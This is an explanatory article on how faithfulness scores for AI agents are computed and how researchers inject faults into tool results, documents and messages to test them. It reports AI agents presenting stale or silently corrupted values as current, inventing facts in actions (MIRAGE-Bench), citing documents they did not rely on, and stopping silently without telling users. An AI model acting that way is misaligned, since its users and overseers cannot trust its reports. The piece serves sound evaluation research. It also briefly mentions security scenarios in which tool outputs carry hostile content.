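# Faithfulness Scores of AI Agents on Clean Inputs and Under Injected Faults

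## Why an agent's sources have to be tested along with its answers

A faithfulness score is the share of the claims in an AI system's answer that a stated reference text supports. If an answer makes ten claims and the reference text supports nine of them, the score is 0.9. Developers also call it a grounding or groundedness score, and they use it to check that a system that reads documents before answering keeps to their contents. They usually measure it on intact documents. Deployed systems also read stale records, truncated search results and corrupted files, and a score from intact documents doesn't show how they handle damaged ones. One way to find out is fault injection, which means deliberately introducing a controlled error to see how a system behaves. Researchers run the same task with intact documents and again with damaged ones, then compare the results.

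An agent is a language model (a program that learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text) that works through a task in steps, calling other programs and reading what they return. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which programmers fix the order of the steps in advance. An agent's model chooses the next step as it goes. For example, a customer-service agent might look up an order, read the returns policy, decide that the policy covers the case and issue the refund, even though nobody specified that sequence beforehand.

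### What reaches the model

A language model can draw on what it retained from training and on its context, the text it is currently given. Anything recent or private, such as yesterday's sales or a patient's chart, has to be supplied in the context. Some of this information comes from retrieval, in which a search program compares the question with a collection of documents and adds the best-matching passages to the context. Some comes from memory, notes that the surrounding software stored earlier and now adds back.

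The rest comes from tool calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the sequence. An application sends the model the user's message, a list of tools, and a description of each tool's inputs. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and inputs. Code outside the model runs the operation, such as a database query, and adds the output to the conversation. The application then sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model writes an answer instead of another request, or the process reaches a limit.

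The model has no direct access to the database. It receives the tool's description and the returned result, but not the code that produced the result. Suppose a shop's order table lists a parcel as shipped, but the lookup tool reads from a copy last refreshed yesterday and returns "processing". The result has the right order number and format, and nothing in it shows that it is out of date. This result is part of the delivered context, which is the text that reached the model in a run, whether or not it was corrupted. The order table is the authoritative source, which is the uncorrupted record behind that text.

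An agent can check a tool result by calling the tool again, trying another tool, or noticing that a value makes no sense. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gives the examples of a fuel level higher than the tank can hold and a list that has lost an item since the agent last read it. But a repeated lookup only brings in more text through the same kind of channel, and if both tools read from the same outdated copy, the second result will agree with the first. *Building effective agents* recommends that agents get "ground truth" from their environment at each step, and offers tool results as an example. This is sensible advice for a coding agent that runs its own tests, but it depends on the tool results being correct.

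### Supported, correct, or both

An answer is supported if the reference text, normally the context the agent was given, backs its claims. It is correct if it matches the known right answer, whatever the context contained.

An agent might be asked what year Newton published the *Principia* and given an encyclopedia passage to work from. The correct year is 1687. If the passage gives 1687 and the agent answers 1687, the answer is supported and correct. If a typo has changed the year in the passage to 1678 and the agent repeats it, the answer is supported but wrong. If the agent reads 1678 but answers 1687 because the model learned the date in training, the answer is correct but unsupported by the passage.

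Experiments have shown these splits. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) placed a software layer between a language model and its tools that could corrupt the tools' replies. The tasks were simple, such as converting 150 euros to dollars at a rate of 1.1 or splitting a restaurant bill, and the three OpenAI models tested are now old. In 45 runs, the layer altered the reply slightly, by adding a random offset to a number or changing one character of text. In 24 of those runs, the agent gave a wrong answer with no sign of a problem. (The paper's text gives 26, but its table of outcomes adds up to 24.) The agents did much better when the replies were grossly garbled, giving the right answer in 37 of 45 runs. Apparently they recognised that the replies were garbled, stopped using the tool and solved the problem themselves.

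In another 45 runs, the tool was blocked and would never reply. The agent answered correctly in 15 of them, each time without calling the blocked tool, so no tool result supported those answers. These answers aren't clearly unsupported, though, because the user's question often contained all the numbers the agent needed. A grader who counts the question as part of the reference text would pass many of them. With five tasks and three repetitions per model, the exact proportions mean little, but the study has clear cases of tools leading agents to wrong answers and of agents answering correctly without a tool.

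When documents are intact, an answer they support is normally correct, so a faithfulness score is a reasonably good proxy for correctness. This stops being true when the documents are damaged, because the score measures only whether the answer matches the passage the agent read. An agent that repeats the misprinted 1678 gets a perfect score, while one that gives the correct answer instead loses points.

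### Clean runs and faulted runs

A clean test set is a collection of tasks with known answers in which the documents, tool results and stored notes are all intact. Its results describe how an agent works under those conditions, but a benchmark score is easily mistaken for a property of the agent alone. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, criticises well-known agent benchmarks for reporting success rates from single runs under idealised conditions. Even with no faults in the tools, rewording the tasks (for example, with synonyms, reordered instructions or distracting details) lowered the success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%.

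A little arithmetic shows how much a clean score leaves open. Let *c* be the agent's average score with intact context, *f* its average score with damaged context, and *p* the share of runs in deployment in which the context is damaged. The average in deployment is then

(1 − *p*) × *c* + *p* × *f*.

With *c* at 0.96 and *p* at 0.05, the average could be anything from 0.912 to 0.962, depending on *f*. No amount of testing on clean tasks narrows that range, because *f* does not enter into any of those tests. (Nor do they give a value for *p*. Fault injection doesn't either, since the experimenter decides how often the faults occur.)

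To learn about *f*, researchers compare a clean run of a task with a faulted run, in which the same agent does the same task with an injected fault. *SSCBench* (2026) describes the typical procedure. The experimenter picks a task and an agent, intervenes at one of the agent's tool calls, records everything the agent does, and derives an outcome from the record, such as whether the agent completed the task or carried the false information into a later action. For *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), the experimenters wrote 30 multi-step tasks and built a fresh set of files, small databases and mock web servers for every run. They ran each task once clean and once for every type of fault that its tools could plausibly suffer. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses the same comparison to study an error in a tool's input rather than its output. The experimenters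 inserted a wrong but well-formed input into a tool call and estimated its effect against a clean run of the same task.

Pairing a clean run with a faulted run of the same task controls for the task's difficulty. A hard task lowers both scores, so a low score on the faulted run is not evidence that the fault did harm until it is compared with the clean score.

Two runs of an agent can differ even without a fault, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and an early change in wording can lead the agent to act differently. Kraishan ran six models through 24 tasks in simulated environments, such as a file system, a trading account and travel booking, and compared pairs of fault-free runs. The two runs left the environment in the same final state only 63.3% of the time. The figure was 84.4% for the most consistent model and 41.7% for the three least consistent. Comparing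 one clean run with one faulted run therefore provides only weak evidence that the fault caused a difference, and an experimenter has to know how much two clean runs differ before attributing a difference to the fault.

### Where fault injection comes from

Fault injection is much older than language models. It comes from dependability engineering, the study of whether computer systems keep working properly when parts of them fail. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, a 1997 survey by Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, describes engineers forcing false signals onto the pins of a chip, bombarding chips with heavy ions, and overwriting memory by software to see whether a system would detect the error and recover. One Swedish apparatus exposed one of two processors to radiation and kept the other as a reference, so that a difference between them revealed a flipped bit. This was already a comparison of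 a clean run with a faulted one. Netflix (2011) later described on its technology blog how it had brought the practice to live services with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off the company's own servers at random during the working day. The post compared this to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway on a Sunday afternoon to make sure you can change one on the motorway at night. By 2017 Netflix engineers called such experiments chaos engineering and had a set of principles for running them.

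Those experiments mostly look for services that stop or slow down. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) lists the faults that Netflix used: terminated servers, added delays, failed requests and the loss of a whole region. The main measure was the number of users who start a video each second, compared between users who got the fault and users who did not. This measure suits a streaming service because it drops at once when people cannot watch anything.

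Earlier engineers did consider bad data. Hsueh and colleagues cover corrupted memory and corrupted messages at some length, and Basiri and colleagues list malformed data among the inputs worth trying. Ariel Tseitlin, who managed Netflix's cloud systems, wrote in ACM Queue in 2013 that a dead server is relatively easy to deal with, but an unhealthy server that still works is harder to detect. But these engineers judged a system by whether it caught the error, recovered and stayed available. As Kraishan remarks, that tradition measures recovery and not awareness, because conventional software has no awareness.

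An agent can pass on all those counts and still give its user a wrong answer, even though the tool replied promptly, the agent finished on time and no error appeared in any log. In Iannillo's experiment, slightly wrong numbers from the tools misled the agents. Slow tools, a standard worry in a streaming service, did no harm, because the agents waited and answered correctly in all 45 runs.

Kraishan's larger experiment, with 1,920 trials, compared loud faults, where a tool returns an explicit error, with silent faults, where it returns well-formed but wrong or incomplete data. Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so part of that 58.8% may be false alarms. The measure may also miss some detections, because an agent that noticed a problem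 but wrote nothing about it counted as not having noticed. The wrong values had little effect on the final state of the environment, which matched that of a clean run about as often as a second clean run did. A false value that an agent only reads can leave every file and booking correct and still end up in what the agent tells the user.

Some researchers now test for this, as Iannillo's and Kraishan's experiments show. *The Fault You Never Inject*, a May 2026 blog post on tianpan.co, claims that almost nobody does. That may well be true of companies testing their own products, but the post has no survey to support it.

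A faithfulness score usually compares an answer with the context delivered to the agent. It seems suited to such cases because it checks the answer's content, not just whether an answer arrived. But in a faulted run, the experimenter has damaged the context that serves as the reference. How does the score change when the task stays the same but the context is damaged, and what does that change mean?

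## How a faithfulness score is computed

Most tools compute the score in three steps. They split the answer into single claims, check each claim against the reference text, and divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims:

faithfulness score = supported claims ÷ all claims

Promptfoo is a program that tests language-model applications. Its help page *Context faithfulness* gives an example in which the reference text is "Paris is the capital of France" and the answer is "Paris, with 2.2 million residents, is France's capital". The text supports the claim that Paris is the capital but doesn't mention the number of residents, so one of the answer's two claims is supported and the score is 0.5.

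Ragas' *Faithfulness*, the help page of a similar tool, has an example about Albert Einstein. In the source text, he is German-born and his birth date is 14 March 1879. The answer also gives Germany as his birthplace, but gives the date as 20 March 1879. One of the two claims is supported, so the score is again 0.5, although the Paris answer added something to its source and this one contradicted its source.

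*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) described this procedure for systems that retrieve documents before answering. A language model did both the splitting and the checking. With one prompt, it turned each sentence of the answer into one or more statements. With a second prompt, which contained the documents and the statements, it briefly explained whether the documents supported each statement and then gave a yes or no. Developers can run the method on questions that have no answer key.

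To test the Ragas faithfulness score, the researchers had ChatGPT answer questions about 50 Wikipedia pages on recent events, once with the page and once without. Two people then judged which answer in each pair was more faithful to the page. Ragas matched their choice 95% of the time, compared with 72% for simply asking ChatGPT to rate each answer from 0 to 10. This was a fairly easy test, because one answer in each pair came from a model that had not seen the page. It shows that the score can separate a grounded answer from a largely ungrounded one, but not that a difference between 0.85 and 0.90 is meaningful.

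Current tools mostly keep the three steps, and the OECD lists the same formula in its catalogue of metrics for trustworthy AI. But the score depends on how the model splits the answer into claims. If the Paris answer also said that Paris is a city and that it is in France, a judge would probably accept both claims, and the score would rise to 3/4 even though the population figure is still unsupported. Leaving something out doesn't lower the score, because the formula counts only the claims that the answer makes, so an agent that reads a drug's dose and a warning about it but reports only the dose scores 1.0.

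### Fractions and all-or-nothing verdicts

The formula gives every claim the same weight. If a patient summary makes ten claims and the only unsupported one is the dose, it scores 0.9, which passes at the threshold in Promptfoo's example.

Some tools give an all-or-nothing verdict instead. In a test from the software company DataRobot, a judge (a language model that grades another model's output) gives an answer 1 if the context fully supports it and 0 otherwise. The patient summary would get 0, as would a summary with ten unsupported claims. Long answers are also more likely to fail. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a two-claim answer passes about 90% of the time and a ten-claim answer about 60%. A fault that makes an agent write less could therefore raise its pass rate even if its claims are no more reliable.

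Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has a judge rate faithfulness on five levels from 0 to 1. An answer passes at 0.5, the level for replies with "both faithful and unfaithful elements", so a pass is much weaker evidence of faithfulness than a pass in DataRobot's test.

### Claims that the text does not settle

The reference text in the Paris example neither supports nor contradicts the population figure. Ragas and Promptfoo count such a claim as unsupported, even if it is true. According to DataRobot's documentation, this is intentional, because the test is meant to catch answers that go beyond the context. In Mastra, another toolkit, the judge answers "yes", "no" or "unsure", and only "yes" counts as support.

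Under the default rule in DeepEval's *Faithfulness*, a claim instead counts as truthful unless it contradicts the text, so the Paris answer would score 1.0. (The same page also says that a true claim missing from the text counts as unfaithful, which fits an optional setting better than the default.) *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, by a developer who writes as eyanpen, describes a system that gave a detailed answer about how mobile networks set up a connection, although the documents it had retrieved were little more than tables of contents. The judge marked all 20 claims as undecided, and the score was 1.00. With the option to penalise undecided claims switched on, the same verdicts gave 0.00. That option can also penalise sound claims, because the judge marked a reasonable summary of detailed passages as undecided too.

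*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) found the same problem with 250 medical questions. DeepEval's score was between 0.893 and 0.902 with five different search methods, but rose to 0.978 when the model was given no documents, because there was nothing to contradict. An agent whose tool returns an empty result is in a similar position, so a fault could improve its score under this rule.

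Suppose an answer makes ten claims, of which the text supports six, contradicts one and does not mention three. The scoring rules give this answer very different scores. For example, ax-foundry's evaluation tool adds points for supported claims and subtracts points for contradicted ones.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ragas, Promptfoo, Mastra: count supported claims | 6/10 | 0.6 |
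| DeepEval, default: count claims that are not contradicted | 9/10 | 0.9 |
| DeepEval, undecided claims penalised | 6/10 | 0.6 |
| ax-foundry: +1 supported, 0 not mentioned, −1 contradicted | (6 − 1)/10 | 0.5 |
| ax-foundry, strict: −1 for claims not mentioned as well | (6 − 4)/10 | 0.2 |
| DataRobot: all or nothing | one failure is enough | 0 |

### Refusals and dropped qualifiers

An agent whose tool has failed may reply that it could not get the figure. This honest failure is often the best reply available. If the splitting step finds no claims in it, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined, so the developer has to decide how to count the reply. Suppose an agent answers eight questions with an average score of 0.9 and refuses two. Its overall average is 0.90 if the refusals are left out, 0.92 if each counts as 1, and 0.72 if each counts as 0.

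The splitting step may also treat a refusal as a claim. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked models three-part questions and gave them material that often covered only some of the parts. He found that Ragas counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported because the material doesn't contain that statement. Ragas scored all 20 responses in his comparison below 1, including five he had judged free of unsupported claims. He concluded that such metrics don't suit cases where the context is incomplete and withholding an answer is correct. Many faulted runs meet both conditions.

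How refusals are scored can also change which system looks better. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, compared several systems on 90 answerable and 10 unanswerable questions. Two systems scored about 0.10 higher than a more cautious one on the answerable questions but slightly lower over all 100, because the cautious system earned full credit for refusing the unanswerable ones. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. The cautious system's refusals were not always right, since it had retrieved at least one relevant passage in about half of the cases where it refused an answerable question.

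Agents can also stop without saying anything. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, agents silently withheld every critical action in 17.8% of the runs where they should have abstained. The main score counts this as failure because the agent tells the user nothing. Giving silent stops half credit barely changed the ranking of the 17 models (a rank correlation of 0.958 with the original). Full credit changed the ranking more (0.809) and raised one model's score by 24.1 percentage points.

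A dropped qualifier is harder to spot than a refusal. Where Mohammadi's material had "most programmes require 6.5" on an English test, one answer had "the score needed is 6.5". If that is the answer's only claim, a lenient judge gives 1 and a strict one gives 0. The ax-foundry rule gives 0.5, because it awards half a point when a claim gets the subject right but exaggerates its certainty. After Mohammadi told the models to use only the material, most remaining errors were of this kind. A small Claude judge flagged an unsupported addition in 2% of one model's answers to covered parts, and a larger Claude judge flagged one in 17% of the same answers.

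### How tools check a claim

Instead of a judge, Ragas can use a small, free entailment model, Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open, which classifies whether one text implies another. Such models take little compute, but tool outputs often look quite unlike the prose they were trained on. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) tested related classifiers, which mark the unsupported words in an answer. It scored them by F1, which here runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a classifier finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. A classifier trained on errors in document-based answers scored 10.7 at locating values that contradicted a tool's output. The same classifier trained on ToolHACE's own examples scored 59.3. Some of that gain may come from learning how the researchers made their examples, since many of the errors were artificial.

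A judge needs no special training and handles paraphrase and varied formats better. However, *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) reports that fluent text often misleads judges of summaries. On ToolHACE, three models used as judges averaged about 65 at classifying whole answers and scored between 38 and 58 at detecting omissions.

Code can check whether the values in an answer appear in the tool output. Ivanov and colleagues labelled some of their examples this way. They deleted fields from a tool's output, let a model answer, and marked any value that the shortened output no longer supported. This check is fast and gives the same result every time. But if a tool returns 15 "buy" and 20 "hold" recommendations for a share and the agent swaps the two numbers, the check finds no error because both are still in the output. It also flags correct sums and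 rounded figures as unsupported, because they don't appear in the output. And it can't check a claim that contains no specific values, such as "analysts are mostly cautious".

### How accurate the judges are

Judges do fairly well when they compare a single claim with a short passage. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a judge assessed 70 pairs, each made up of a medical claim and a quotation offered in support. It agreed with one annotator on 91.4% of the pairs and with the other on 88.6%, while the annotators agreed with each other on 91.4%. Whenever the judge disagreed with an annotator, the judge was stricter. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found agreement between 80.4% and 95.0%, depending on the judge and the annotator. There, too, an annotator had accepted claims that one model flagged as overstated.

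Two graders can have similar average scores and still disagree about individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), people and a judge graded the groundedness of a student-policy assistant's answers from 0 to 2. Their averages were almost equal, at 1.632 and 1.667, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.400. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge was too generous on some answers and too harsh on others, and these errors largely cancelled out in the average.

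Errors are harder to detect in long records of an agent's work than in ordinary text. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, planted errors in such records, for example by having the agent misread a tool result, and asked 14 models to detect them. The best accuracy was 72.36% in English and 64.55% in Chinese, compared with about 84% for factual errors in ordinary text. A model that always replied "uncertain" would have scored 50%, because that reply earned half a point.

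Changing the judge can also change how models compare. Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B without telling either to keep to the material. The smaller Claude judge scored Haiku as handling 54% of question parts correctly and Llama 44%. The larger judge's figures were 30% and 32%, too close to tell the models apart. The study had only 30 cases, and the 10-point difference under the smaller judge was barely statistically significant.

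Consistent errors also shrink differences between scores. Let *s* be the true share of supported claims, *a* the share of unsupported claims that the judge wrongly accepts, and *b* the share of supported claims that it wrongly rejects. The measured score is then

*s* × (1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*) × *a*.

If *a* is 0.20 and *b* is 0.05, a true score of 0.90 is measured as 0.875 and a true score of 0.60 as 0.65, so the real difference of 0.30 shrinks to 0.225. This calculation assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates in both sets of answers, which may not be true if damaged text is harder to judge.

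### Scoring actions as well as answers

An agent makes claims and takes actions before it writes its final answer. The Strands judge grades the latest reply against the whole conversation, including the tool results. In *TEA-Bench* (2026), a test of emotional-support agents, a judge splits the reply into minimal facts after every turn and looks for each one in the user's earlier statements or the tool results. The judge ignores words of comfort and generic advice, which need no source.

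An action such as clicking a button contains no claims to split. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead check whether an action is faithful to the agent's instructions, its history of earlier steps and what it currently observes. They ran agents in simulated workplaces, websites and software projects, and picked out moments where an agent was likely to go wrong. They saved all the information available to the agent at each of these moments, then gave the same snapshot to different models and asked each for the next action.

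A judge read the model's written reasoning and its action, and gave 2 points for a faithful action, 1 for an incomplete one and 0 for a hallucinated one. In one snapshot, the agent needs a list of people who attended a meeting, and a simulated colleague asks which department organised it. The snapshot doesn't contain the answer. One DeepSeek model replied that it was Engineering and got 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user and got 2. A model would get 1 if, for example, it kept searching for a form field that doesn't exist without inventing it or reporting the problem. The models that the researchers could test in full hallucinated between 29.0% and 44.2% of their actions. These models are now old, and the researchers chose situations that tend to cause errors, so the figures are not rates for ordinary use.

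The judges were less reliable here than in the studies of single claims. Three judges matched the human grade on 75.6% to 76.9% of the 160 actions that people had also graded. When the researchers reran the main judge with some randomness in its output, it gave the same grade as before in 82% to 85% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones. An agent can also go wrong without hallucinating, for example by opening the wrong page because it doesn't know the website. But when an observation is damaged, an action can be unfaithful to what the agent saw and still work, as when the agent opens a file that a truncated file list omitted.

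Code can also check some actions. *StateMirror* (2026) describes a program that identifies the assumptions behind a coding agent's next command, such as a certain file being in the current folder, and checks them before the command runs. If a check is inconclusive, the program lets the assumption pass, much as DeepEval does with undecided claims. But it checks the live environment, not the text the agent read, so it would also flag an agent that had faithfully followed an outdated file list.

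### Support without reliance

All these checks compare an output with a text, but they don't show that the model got the output from that text. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about citations. Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The paper calls this citation correct because the document supports the statement, but faithful only if the document also influenced the statement. If the model already knew the answer and then looked for a document to match, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and the reader sees the same words either way. A faithfulness score measures something close to what the paper calls correctness.

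They tested this with Command-R+, a model from Cohere designed to answer from documents and cite them. After the model answered a question, they took a short phrase it had given a citation for, such as "Carl Weathers" as the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. They added the phrase to a document that didn't support the answer, in this case one about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but also cited the Nixon document.

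When the altered document was a random one, the model cited it in 12% of the cases where its answer stayed the same. The figure was 57% for documents the model had considered relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. The abstract's claim that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness" goes too far, because the experiment measured how often one model cited a planted phrase, and 57% was the highest of three results. The results are good evidence that the model sometimes chooses citations by matching words, but they don't show what share of its ordinary citations are unfaithful.

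Wallat and colleagues also describe a more direct test, changing the relevant fact in the cited document, but they did not run it. A model that relied on the document should then either change its statement or reach the same one from a different document or from memory. If the answer stays the same, it is hard to tell what happened without looking inside the model. But if an agent repeatedly dates the *Principia* to 1687 when the passage has 1687, and to 1678 when the passage has 1678, it is taking the date from the passage.

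## How faults are injected into what an agent reads

A simple way to inject a fault is to change a date in a passage from 1687 to 1678 and ask the same question again. This takes more work with an agent, because the passage usually arrives in the middle of the run, as the result of a tool call the agent chose to make. The experimenter therefore puts a program between the agent and its tools. The program passes most results through unchanged and alters the one under study.

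### One injection from start to finish

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes an open-source program of this kind. The program works with tools that an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. One of its test tasks is to give the most recent figure for India's population.

The agent first does the task with its tools working normally. AgentCheck saves every tool response, along with the tool's name, the inputs and the position of the call in the run. In this clean run, the lookup tool returns a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. The experimenter then chooses a call and a fault to inject into its response, here an outdated value.

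The same agent now starts the task again. When it makes a call that it also made in the clean run, AgentCheck retrieves the saved response *r* and returns

*g*(*r*) if this is the chosen call, and *r* if it is not,

where *g* is the injector, the function that makes the change. In the India task, *g* replaces the 2024 figure with 1,210,569,573, from the 2011 census. The altered response has the usual format and contains no error message, though its year field shows 2011.

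The saved responses keep the rest of the run constant. If a live tool returned different data the second time, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the fault or the new data had changed the agent's behaviour. This control lasts only while the agent repeats its earlier calls, because AgentCheck has no saved response for a new call and sends that call to the real tool. The clean run also uses real tools, so Mazumder and Lia intend live comparisons for tools that only read data or that run in isolation.

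The experimenter also needs a record of the change. AgentCheck shows the two runs side by side and marks the first step where they differ. AgentChaos, another injector, logs the original output next to the altered one for every call it changes. With both versions, a grader can compare the answer with what the agent read and with what it would have read without the fault.

Mazumder and Lia gave the India task to five agent configurations. Three presented the 2011 figure as current, one pointed out that the census was old and added a 2024 estimate, and one gave the 2024 figure. The tool result supports the number the first three gave, but not their claim that it is current. A faithfulness score would reflect this only if the judge treated "current" as a separate claim.

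The full suite has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. Four types are tool failures: timeouts, server errors, denied permissions and renamed fields. Another four are defects in the data: outdated values, contradictions between tools, answers to a different question, and empty results. The last four are security faults, in which a tool's output or description contains hostile content. On average, the five configurations passed 92% of the scenarios in both the tool-failure and security groups, but only 47.5% of the data-defect scenarios.

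Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-defect scenarios themselves and advise treating the findings as a hypothesis. The scores also vary more between batches than the study's design suggests. With no protective measures, the Llama agent passed 1 of 10 scenarios with irrelevant answers in one batch and 3 of 10 in another, so small differences in scores on a single fault type are weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

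### What a silent fault has to satisfy

To test whether an agent will question a normal-looking result, researchers need a false value that is plausible and passes the format checks. If a tool returned minus four as India's population, the agent could spot the error without knowing anything about India. If the tool returned a word where the software expects a number, the software might reject the result before the agent read it. Either run would instead test how the agent handles an obvious error.

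In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built 167 sets of matched tests from e-commerce workflows in commercial use. Within each set, the agent receives the same record of earlier steps except for one value, which is correct, silently wrong, or replaced by an explicit failure. In a silently wrong version, for example, a profile tool might label a viewer of local football videos as interested in "blockchain" because one of the videos mentioned blockchain-based fan tokens.

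Every set had to pass four checks. The wrong value had to fit the format, be plausible, and differ in meaning from the correct one. The explicit failure had to be unmistakable. Nothing in the question or the record could reveal the tampering. The correct and wrong values had to lead to answers a grader could tell apart. Even after these checks, a judge found that the wrong value would leave the business outcome unchanged in 21 of the 167 sets, so the fault could make an agent's report wrong without making its decision wrong. For example, an average watch time of 77 seconds instead of 64 doesn't change the decision if the rule depends only on whether the time exceeds 60.

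A timeout tests how the agent responds when it knows that data is missing. The agent can try again, look elsewhere or report that it has no figure. A silent fault comes with no warning, so to catch one the agent has to compare the value with something else, such as an earlier result, the user's question or what the model learned in training.

All ten models in RITE completed fewer tasks with silent errors than with explicit failures. They completed 72% to 83% of tasks when given the correct value, 51% to 56% when given an explicit failure, and 28% to 40% when given a silently wrong value. Kraishan found a gap between how often agents notice loud faults and how often they notice silent ones, and it is just as wide when timeouts are the only loud fault counted. His silent fault kept a result's type and shape but changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field.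 Timeouts and silent faults both typically occurred at the second step, so timing does not explain the gap.

An agent can catch a silent fault only if it has counterevidence, meaning material visible to it that is enough to contradict the falsehood. In the India task, the year field shows that the figure is not current. In RITE, the agent can repeat the lookup and get the correct value. Zhang and colleagues excluded outdated values from RITE because recognising them requires dated evidence that the agents did not have.

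Real services don't always provide such evidence. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examines 15 public research APIs, interfaces through which programs request data. Eleven of them returned a normal-looking but wrong result for at least one plausible mistake in a request, for example by ignoring a misnamed filter. Such a response alone doesn't reveal the fault. If an agent has no counterevidence and no way to get any, it isn't careless to repeat the false value, and the faulted run measures only how much harm the bad data does.

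### Four ways to classify a fault

Faults differ in where they enter, whether they are loud or silent, how long they last, and whether someone caused them on purpose. These properties are largely independent. For example, the shop's outdated order status is a silent, accidental fault in a tool result that lasts until the next refresh.

A fault can enter through any channel that brings text to the model. A fault in the document store can reach every agent that retrieves the affected passage. A fault in a tool result, such as an outdated census figure, may affect only one lookup. A fault in memory can remove something the agent knew earlier, for example when the surrounding software deletes the first messages of a long conversation.

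The acknowledgement of a write, the reply that confirms an action, can also go missing. In an example from *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), an agent updates a support ticket and the response is lost. If the agent tries again, it may apply the update twice. If it assumes the first attempt worked, it may hide the fact that the update never happened. Xu replayed recorded model responses through different versions of the software that carries out an agent's actions. When the confirmation was lost or late, a simpler version repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and a version with safeguards against duplicates never did. No model ran during these trials, so they don't show what an agent would have told its user. This kind of fault leaves little for a faithfulness score to measure, because the delivered context may contain nothing false and lack only the confirmation.

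Faults can also be injected into messages between agents on a team, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *When Messages Go Wrong*. In one run, they removed three required pieces of evidence from a message on its way to a checking agent. The message was still readable, and the checking agent accepted it when it should have rejected it. The final answer happened to be correct, but the run counted as a failure because the required evidence was missing.

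Their results also show how much a fault's visibility depends on its form. Among failed runs with complete records, 76.2% of those with a partly delivered message gave no immediate sign of failure. The figure was 26.3% for messages with corrupted meaning and zero for missed deadlines. A truncated list looks damaged if it breaks off in the middle of a word, but complete if it ends right after the tenth of 20 entries.

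How long a fault lasts determines whether retrying helps. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, distinguish transient faults, which soon clear on their own, intermittent faults, which come and go, and permanent faults, which last until someone fixes them. AgentCheck alters a single call, so a second attempt can get the real response. When Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries to the Llama agent, its passes on timeouts rose from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10. Retries would not help if a service had shut down permanently. They also didn't help with outdated values (3 of 10 passes, compared with 4 without retries), because there was no error to trigger a retry.

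To make their mix of faults realistic, Iannillo and colleagues had a language model classify 57,240 discussion threads from public repositories of MCP tools. They built their fault profile from the 13,824 failures whose type and duration the model could identify. Of these, 91.3% were permanent. By type, 71.2% were explicit errors and 19.1% were results with wrong or badly formed content and no error message. These percentages describe reported problems rather than all faults that occur in use. Iannillo and colleagues note that such reports over-represent persistent, reproducible failures. Silent faults are probably under-reported because people can only report what they notice.

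Finally, a fault can be accidental or adversarial, and the text may not show which. An outdated price can be identical to one that someone planted, and an agent that believes one will believe the other. The term "poisoned context" covers both kinds of fault. But accidental faults occur regardless of the task, whereas an attacker can choose which record to falsify and can add instructions to the false facts. An attacker could therefore do more harm than a test with accidental faults shows. Iannillo and colleagues leave attackers out of their study, while AgentCheck includes them in its security scenarios.

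### Where the main injectors intervene

AgentCheck and MCP-Injector, the program that Iannillo and colleagues built, both change what tools return. MCP-Injector can also keep a fault going over many calls. It reads each call, decides whether to inject a fault, makes the change and records it. In the comparison runs, it stays running but changes nothing, so any delay or error it causes affects runs with and without injected faults. Its wrong values are cruder than AgentCheck's. It replaces random characters, swaps words or changes a value's type, so some of the results are bound to look odd.

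AgentChaos intercepts the language model's replies and can change them before the agent's software receives them. It has six basic faults: an error, a timeout, an empty reply, a truncated reply, garbled characters, and a reply in the wrong format. Each can affect either the text of the reply or the tool call in it, and can occur once, on every model call, at random on 30% of model calls, or on the first three. These options give 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 configurations. Eight compound faults and nine that vary the position of the fault bring the total to 65.

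An altered reply can enter the conversation, where the model reads it at its next step. But AgentChaos does not change tool results, so it cannot directly make a database return an old record. The closest it comes is putting a wrong value into a tool call, so that the tool correctly answers a request the model didn't intend.

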